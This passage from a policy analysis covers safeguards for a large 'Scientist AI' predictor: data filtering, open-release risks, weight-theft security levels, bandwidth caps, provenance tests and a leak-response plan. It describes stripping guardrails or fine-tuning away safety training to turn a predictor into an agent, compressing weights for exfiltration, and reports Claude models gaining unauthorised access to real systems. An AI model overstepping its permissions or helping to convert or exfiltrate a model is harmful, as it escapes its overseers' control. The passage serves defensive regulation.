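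Differences in the filters, models and tests may explain why 100,000 tokens undid filtering in one experiment and 305 million did not in another. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical writing in general, which probably depends largely on vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues asked about specific facts, each of which may appear in only a few documents. Filtering seems to offer the most protection when an attacker needs many separate facts that are hard to find elsewhere.

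### Why agency is harder to remove

Filtering training data may not stop a model from being fine-tuned into an agent, because pursuing a goal looks more like a general tendency than like a fact about a virus. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. They tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

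Most human writing also contains some of the knowledge behind agency, and a model might need very little of it to learn how people pursue goals. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from small amounts of French in English documents. If the same is true of agency, a filter would have to remove most human writing to keep a model from learning it.

Even if a filter could keep a predictor from learning about agents and consequences, the predictor would lose its value. Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to understand dangerous agents, including those that deceive people or tamper with their own rewards, so that it can predict what they will do. Its guardrail also has to estimate what will happen if the system releases an answer.

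Suppressing this knowledge during training would also conflict with the safety argument for Scientist AI, which requires training to aim at the right probabilities. Glarou and Jaggi's method deliberately makes a model's predictions worse in one subject, so applying it to human behaviour would train a Predictor to give wrong probabilities about what people do. It would also make predictions worse in neighbouring subjects. In the billion-parameter model, suppressing medicine barely affected the prediction of general text, but it raised the error on biology questions several times as much as the error on general questions. For agency, the neighbouring subjects would be economics, politics and law, which are much of what customers would pay a predictor to forecast.

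Filtering also doesn't stop someone from later giving the model the information that was removed. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. Someone could similarly give a predictor a manual for the tools they wanted it to use.

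A developer could still remove some narrower material from the training data, such as transcripts of AI agents at work, which teach the exact format of tool calls. Leaving them out is sensible but would only briefly delay someone converting the model into an agent, since the base model that Singhal and colleagues turned into a coding agent had been trained on almost none.

Dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a toxin, could also be removed from the model. This wouldn't prevent conversion, but it would limit what a converted copy could do. However, the guardrail needs this knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a host could keep such material in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. A predictor's host could similarly restrict the database to the guardrail, so someone who stole only the weights would not get it.

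Nobody can yet say how much any of these measures would slow a conversion, because TamperBench and the filtering experiments tested refusals and factual knowledge rather than agent skills. A suitable test would convert a protected predictor and an unprotected one by several methods and compare the computation each needed to reach the same score on agent tasks. Until someone runs this test on a large predictor, the regulator should assume that filtering and tamper-resistant training do not slow conversion.

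### Whether to release an exempted predictor openly

Open release means publishing the weights for anyone to download. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) gives two main arguments for it. It speeds up research, including on AI safety, and Bengio's own group uses open models. It also spreads power, which matters to Bengio because a few companies or countries with very capable AI could dominate everyone else.

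Outside scrutiny is especially valuable for a model whose safety rests on an unproven argument. Independent researchers with the weights could search for dangerous behaviour the company had missed, or test whether training had favoured dangerous Predictors over harmless ones with the same loss. For example, Hossain and colleagues found weaknesses in published tamper-resistance defences by attacking models that anyone could download. Open release would also help hospitals and universities that can't afford to train a large predictor or don't want to send private data to a company.

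The argument against releasing a predictor's weights is that nobody can recall the copies. Bengio points out that a user can delete the lines of code that contain the safety conditions, or fine-tune away the safety training, and that some people might deliberately give a powerful model goals opposed to humanity's. If 10,000 people download a predictor and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying to convert it, about ten will try. A small, competent group would need only weeks to do it, and no hosting provider would see it happen.

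Few public models are likely to be as capable as one that was too large to train without an exemption. Supporters could argue that withholding one model achieves little when similar ones are already public, but this is a better argument about ordinary models.

A regulator can get much of the benefit of outside scrutiny without the release of the large predictor's weights. Outside researchers could run experiments on the host's machines and take away only the results. The regulator should choose some of these researchers so that the company can't exclude its critics. A company could also publish its training code and release small predictors trained by the same method. Predictors below the compute limit don't need an exemption, but studying them wouldn't reveal weaknesses that appear only in large models. Smaller laboratories could use the large predictor through a subsidised service, but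 they would still depend on the company for access.

An exemption should therefore forbid open release by default. If a company asks for permission, the regulator should judge the predictor as though someone had already converted it into the most capable agent its weights allow, and should approve the release only if it would let anyone run that agent.

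## Protecting weights from theft and finding converted copies

Even if a company never releases its predictor, someone can steal the weights. The exemption's conditions bind the company, its hosts and its customers, but a thief has agreed to none of them. The thief can also run the model without the guardrail and start converting it into an agent immediately.

A predictor's harmlessness is therefore a poor guide to how much protection it needs. In a study of how to secure model weights, RAND (2024) explains that weights combine everything expensive about a model: the chips, the data and the research. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, a thief needs only the weights, the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computation, which RAND put at less than half a cent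 per thousand tokens. Converting a stolen predictor into an agent would add roughly the $16,600 estimated earlier.

A thief would probably also know how to convert the model into an agent. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some research methods can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, whereas weights are a single digital object that a company can secure. A regulator should assume that conversion methods are public and concentrate on protecting the weights.

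Nobody can recall a thief's private copy of a model. Even models on a public website are hard to remove, although the site can delete them. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face took down one model marketed for cyberattacks, but that in July it hosted more than 6,500 whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards.

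### Security levels

RAND's study defines five security levels (SL) by the attackers that a company's defences should stop. The study identifies 38 distinct methods of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study.

| Level | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts |
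| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

The engineer who copied the predictor in earlier examples is an insider. Theft by an insider is the simplest kind, and a company below SL3 is not protected against it. A predictor large enough to need an exemption would also interest governments, so protecting it calls for SL4 or SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes top-level attackers as having state infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public, and it says only that SL5 defences "could plausibly thwart" them.

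It is hard to tell from public statements which level a company has reached. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026, sets a goal of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It doesn't name a RAND level, and "most attackers" could exclude the most capable states. The company aims to finish most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. By January 2027, it wants central records of all its critical AI development work, which AI systems would search for signs of theft or sabotage. It has built prototypes of isolated environments for its main work but put less effort into the matching physical controls.

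Anthropic used to treat SL4 as something it would have to achieve itself. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the company's 2026 safety policy made SL4 a recommendation for the whole industry, without weakening existing protections. Anthropic argues that some commitments make sense only if its competitors match them. This argument is weaker for an exemption, because a regulator can demand the same level from every applicant. The regulator should name the level in the exemption and hire outside testers to attack the applicant's systems, instead of relying on the applicant's description of them.

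One early condition should be that no copy of the weights leaves the data centre without approval. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this is becoming less common. RAND notes that most work with a model doesn't require unrestricted access to the whole weights file. Staff can use an interface that runs the model but doesn't let them copy it.

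### Limits on outgoing data

RAND says that the weights of leading models take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice or prevent. A company can add to this protection by capping how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

A one-terabyte model contains 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, the whole file could leave in

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds,

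or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. With the faster connection, a theft could start and finish overnight. With the slower one, it would have to continue through about three monthly inspections, and it would leave no room on the connection for customers' answers.

The real margin is smaller because a thief can take a compressed copy. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compressing weights makes this kind of theft considerably easier. Even the ordinary 4-bit compression that the hospital used would shrink a model stored at 16 bits per weight to a quarter of its size and cut the 93 days to 23. A regulator should therefore base the cap on the smallest version that still works well, and require an automatic alarm as well as monthly visits.

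A tight bandwidth cap suits a predictor better than a chatbot because a predictor's answers are shorter. At 1 megabit per second, a system can send 125,000 bytes each second. If a probability and its surrounding data take up 1,000 bytes, the system can send 125 answers a second, or 10.8 million a day. A chatbot whose answers average 8,000 bytes could send only about 1.35 million a day. A Scientist AI Predictor could serve many customers through a connection too slow for anyone to steal the weights quickly, provided that the Explainer's statements don't add too much text.

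The cap doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive, so physical security has to be equally strong. Approved transfers, such as sending the hospital its copy, need a faster route, and at least two people should have to authorise its use. The cap also barely slows distillation, because the 3.2 million answers in the earlier query budget, at 1,000 bytes each, could be sent over the connection in about seven hours.

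### Known leaks and recent incidents

By 2024, according to RAND, one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly in one certain case and arguably in a second. The certain case was Meta's LLaMA, which Meta had shared only with approved researchers when copies appeared online in March 2023. The other was a model from the French company Mistral, which spread in January 2024 under the name Miqu. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and attributed it to an employee of a customer with early access. Both leaks happened because the developer had given the weights to outsiders, and neither required a sophisticated attack on the developer. Each registered copy of a predictor at a hospital or cloud provider therefore needs as much protection as the original.

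No theft of a leading company's weights in 2025 or 2026 appears to be publicly confirmed. This is weak evidence that none happened, because a thief leaves the original in place, so a company may not notice the theft, or may notice and not tell anyone.

The incidents that companies have disclosed involved access to models or computer systems, not stolen weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that came to light in April 2026. Contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's systems and used models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, which was exposed for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the flaw from an outside tip and fixed it the same day. If a predictor's exemption relied on the company's own alarms, a similar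 flaw could stay open for longer than it takes to convert the predictor into an agent.

AI agents are also becoming a possible source of attacks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards during tests, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It also describes a case from the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Stokel-Walker mentions that AI agents hacked Hugging Face earlier in the year. RAND's levels describe attackers by their resources and skill, and an amateur with a capable agent may no longer belong at the lowest level. A regulator should have the estimates behind each level redone regularly.

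### Comparing two sets of weights

Suppose investigators find an unregistered model on a seized drive, and the regulator wants to know whether it descends from the exempted predictor. Its hash will not match the predictor's if the thief has trained the model further. The weights are much better evidence, because fine-tuning changes their values without rebuilding the network.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test whether two models grew from the same random starting weights. Each layer of a network contains thousands of small computing units, and their order is an accident of the random start. Training usually leaves each unit in its place. The test works as follows:

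1. Take the weights attached to every unit in one layer of each model. Alternatively, run the same text through both models and record how strongly each unit responds (its activation).
2. Pair each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Check whether the pairs follow the original order, with unit 17 matching unit 17 and so on.
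4. Combine the results from all the layers into a p-value, the probability of so close a match if the models were independent.

An independent model would reproduce the whole order of a 20-unit layer by chance about once in 2.4 × 10¹⁸ attempts. Real layers are far larger, so the test can give overwhelming evidence.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the architecture of Llama-7B, which form 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the software to represent. The p-values for independent models were not unusually small, even for two models that the researchers trained on the same data with the same method but from different random starts. Under the test's assumptions, the regulator can also set the false-alarm rate exactly. A threshold of one in a million will wrongly link an independent model one time in a million, whatever data its developer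 used.

The test detected the relationship even after heavy retraining. One of the descendants, Llemma, had received 750 billion tokens of further training, 37.5% as much as Llama 2's original training, while the conversion estimated earlier uses 10 billion. The test also linked Miqu, Mistral's leaked model, to Meta's openly released Llama 2, so Miqu was itself a derivative.

A more general version works on models with different architectures and can find individual layers that one model took from another. It correctly matched the layers of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to those of the 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had cut down to make it. This would be useful for a Scientist AI Predictor, since someone converting it might replace its output layer and keep the rest. The general version has no mathematically guaranteed false-alarm rate, but its results on 141 pairs of independent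 models looked like those of a test with a guaranteed rate.

Similar training data often causes errors in other methods of identifying a model's descendants. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) compared real descendants of a model with impostors that had a different random start but the same later training. Several existing methods mostly measured whether the later data resembled the original data. A test based on traces of the random start identified the true descendants whether or not the later data resembled the original data. The developer of an exempted predictor should already have a record of the seed for the model's starting weights, because the proof-of-training scheme requires it.

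### Testing a model through its answers

A thief is more likely to run a converted copy behind an online service than to hand over the file. In that case, investigators can only send queries, and the best evidence comes from the order of the training data, which the training transcript also records.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) uses the fact that a language model retains recent training examples slightly better than older ones. Investigators take a random sample of the predictor's training texts, measure the probability the suspect model assigns to each one, and correlate those probabilities with the order in which the texts appeared in the predictor's training. If the developer shuffled the data, an independent model's probabilities cannot depend on that order, even if it was trained on the same texts. Like the comparison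 of weights, the test gives an exact p-value.

The correlation is tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes clear over many texts. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo, with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was around 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. At that threshold, checking 10,000 independent models would have about a one-in-10,000 chance of producing any false alarms. The three weakest results came from small models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also revealed that one Pythia model had evidently been trained on a different version of the dataset than its documentation stated.

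Further training weakens the signal but doesn't quickly erase it. After an OLMo model had trained on another 544 billion tokens, a test based on the order of its earlier data still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰, using 64 million tokens of queries. In a related model, the p-value was below 10⁻⁴ after 2,300 billion tokens, using 256 million tokens of queries. A p-value of 10⁻⁴ is good support for an existing suspicion, but it is too weak for a search through 10,000 models, which would produce about one false match on average.

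The test works best when the service reveals the probability of each token, but Kuditipudi and colleagues also got low p-values by estimating those probabilities from text answers alone. They tested ordinary language models, and nobody has checked whether the probabilities a Scientist AI Predictor gives for statements also carry traces of the training order.

Other tests compare only the models' outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends the same random prompts to a suspect model, its possible parent and a set of unrelated models, then compares the next token each produces. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any of the unrelated models, the test reports that the suspect descends from that parent. On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, the test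 found 80–90% of the real relationships, and 90–95% of the relationships it reported were real. It needed 3,000 random prompts per model, or about 500 well-chosen ones.

This test needs no training records, but its mistakes are harder to control. Two independent medical models may agree because they learned from similar material, and a heavily fine-tuned descendant may no longer resemble its parent. The results also depend heavily on the choice of unrelated models. With only four chosen at random, fewer than 10% of the reported relationships in the more varied collection were real.

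*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) measured how much shared training data makes separately trained models look alike. It compared the most likely next words of 32 models on 250 factual prompts. The average overlap was 0.48 for models trained separately on identical data, but only 0.39 for fine-tuned models and their true parents, and 0.22 for unrelated models. For five models with known parents, the method always placed the parent among the two closest candidates but ranked it first only once. Similar answers can therefore narrow a search to a family of models, but they don't prove which member somebody copied.

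Stolen copies are rare, which makes this worse. Suppose 10 of 10,000 models online descend from the predictor, and a similarity test finds 85% of them but also flags 1% of the unrelated models (the 1% is invented). The regulator would get eight or nine real descendants and about 100 false alarms. It can reasonably use similarity to choose which services to investigate, but before accusing anyone, it should confirm a match with the training-order test and, if it can get the weights, compare those too.

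Sometimes investigators have only text that a suspect model wrote. Kuditipudi and colleagues needed several hundred thousand tokens of such text to get consistent results for an unmodified model. A more sensitive method works with a few hundred tokens, but it requires repeating the last part of the original model's training several times, with the data in a different order each time. For a predictor trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, repeating the last 1% once would take 3 × 10²² FLOP, more than 12 times the estimated compute for the conversion. In tests on very small models, the method also stopped detecting copies once they had been fine-tuned on 1% as many documents as were used in the original training.

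Classifiers that recognise a model's writing style are cheaper but less reliable. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) found that the style of a conversation so far affects how a model writes. Some tests calibrated on fresh conversations wrongly reported a different model in long ones, in the worst case every time. Collecting new reference samples alongside the test cut the false alarm rate to 5.6%, and the improved method detected 81% of sessions in which a different model had answered. With those error rates, a positive result might justify a closer look at a service, but it is far too weak as evidence to end an exemption.

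### Why distilled models are harder to trace

A student model that learned from the predictor's answers contains none of the predictor's weights. Zhu and colleagues' test therefore counts it as independent, which is correct for a test of where weights came from. Wu and colleagues' method similarly placed their five models with known parents near the Qwen and Llama models that had supplied their weights, although all five had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

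A developer can try to plant a pattern in advance that would identify copies. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tested six such fingerprints by training a student model on 1,000 of the marked model's answers. Five were undetectable in the student under every condition tested. The sixth, the paper's own design, could pass to the student if some of the questions fell within the marked subject area. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu and Robey, 2026) chooses the teacher model's words so that a student trained on them will show a detectable bias. In tests on mathematics, dialogue and code, this gave stronger detection with less loss of quality than earlier methods, even when the student's architecture was unknown.

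These methods suit a predictor that writes text, but not a Scientist AI Predictor, because marking its answers would mean falsifying its probabilities. The company's record of queries is better evidence of distillation, as in the campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok described in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). An exemption should require the company to keep that record for years, because a suspicious student model may appear long after the queries stop.

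### What to do after a leak

A thief with sixteen chips might have a working agent in 17 days, so the regulator needs a plan before anything goes missing. The steps should run in this order:

1. Confirm descent. With the suspect's weights in hand, investigators can compare them with the predictor's. With only a service to query, they can use the training-order test. If the only evidence is an unexplained read of the weights file, there is no suspect to test yet, and the regulator should go straight to the next step, since waiting for one to appear could use up the whole conversion time.
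2. Suspend the exemption. The company stops making copies, transferring weights and training new versions until inspectors find out how the weights escaped. This has no effect on the thief, but it prevents a second loss by the same route. Existing services, such as the hospital's, could continue if inspectors find them secure.
3. Notify other parties. These include other governments in the agreement, everyone who holds a registered copy, cloud providers and sites that host models.
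4. Trace the chips that could run or retrain the copy. Cloud providers can look for new customers who rented enough of them after the theft, and inspectors can check the logs of monitored data centres for undeclared training.
5. Reassess exemptions for similar models. Predictors with the same host or the same security design may have the same weakness, and a method that converts one will probably work on its close relatives.

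Companies will be reluctant to report a theft if they could lose their exemption over it. The rule suggested earlier for conversions, which protects a company that reports promptly, would also help with thefts. The reporting duty also has to start with the theft itself, because most of the steps above would come too late once a converted copy has injured someone. California's SB 53 treats stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if death or bodily injury results. An exemption needs a broader definition, like the one in Anthropic's (2026) proposed framework for regulating advanced AI, which would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights.

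Other governments will want to check for themselves whether a model on their territory is the stolen one, but sending them the predictor's weights for comparison would spread the weights further. For a similar problem, Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer disclose the training order of a limited set of texts, such as Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders can run the test with those texts alone.

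Tracing chips is probably the weakest step. A one-terabyte model needs at least thirteen H100s to hold its weights in memory, but a 4-bit version fits on four, and a standard server has eight. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring only for clusters larger than sixteen H100s. Tracing is therefore more likely to find a thief serving thousands of users or training a frontier agent than one running a modest agent on a single server.

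If investigators recover a converted copy, they should study how its maker trained it. Their findings would provide the first real measurement of how long it takes to convert a large predictor, and the regulator could use that measurement to correct the inspection schedule for every other exempted model.

### How much a leak adds

A thief who only wants a capable agent in December 2026 doesn't need to steal a predictor. Stokel-Walker quotes George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, who said in November that models with downloadable weights were getting almost as good as the most advanced ones. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's embrace of open models is closing its gap with the United States. If an exempted predictor were about as capable as today's best closed models,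 a thief would spend weeks converting it for a small lead over downloadable models, and might end up with a clumsier agent than one they could have downloaded.

This is a fair argument against spending heavily to protect an ordinary predictor today. It is weaker for a predictor that is much larger than any public model or that has unusual knowledge of a dangerous subject.

It also depends on other developers continuing to publish better agents. Suppose governments restrict agents worldwide and cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the draft treaty, but exempt a predictor trained with 10²⁶, 100 times the cap. People would keep the open models they had already downloaded, but new ones would have to stay below the cap. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, as in the estimate cited earlier, developers working within the cap would take a little over four years to catch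 up with the predictor. The treaty's limits on research would probably lengthen that time.

In that world, stealing the predictor could be the quickest way to build an agent more capable than any other AI, and the reward for theft would grow each time regulators exempted a larger predictor. SL3 might be enough for a predictor only slightly ahead of public models. Governments would make it a top priority to steal one trained far beyond a worldwide cap, so the regulator should not permit that training run unless the predictor's owner can reach SL5.
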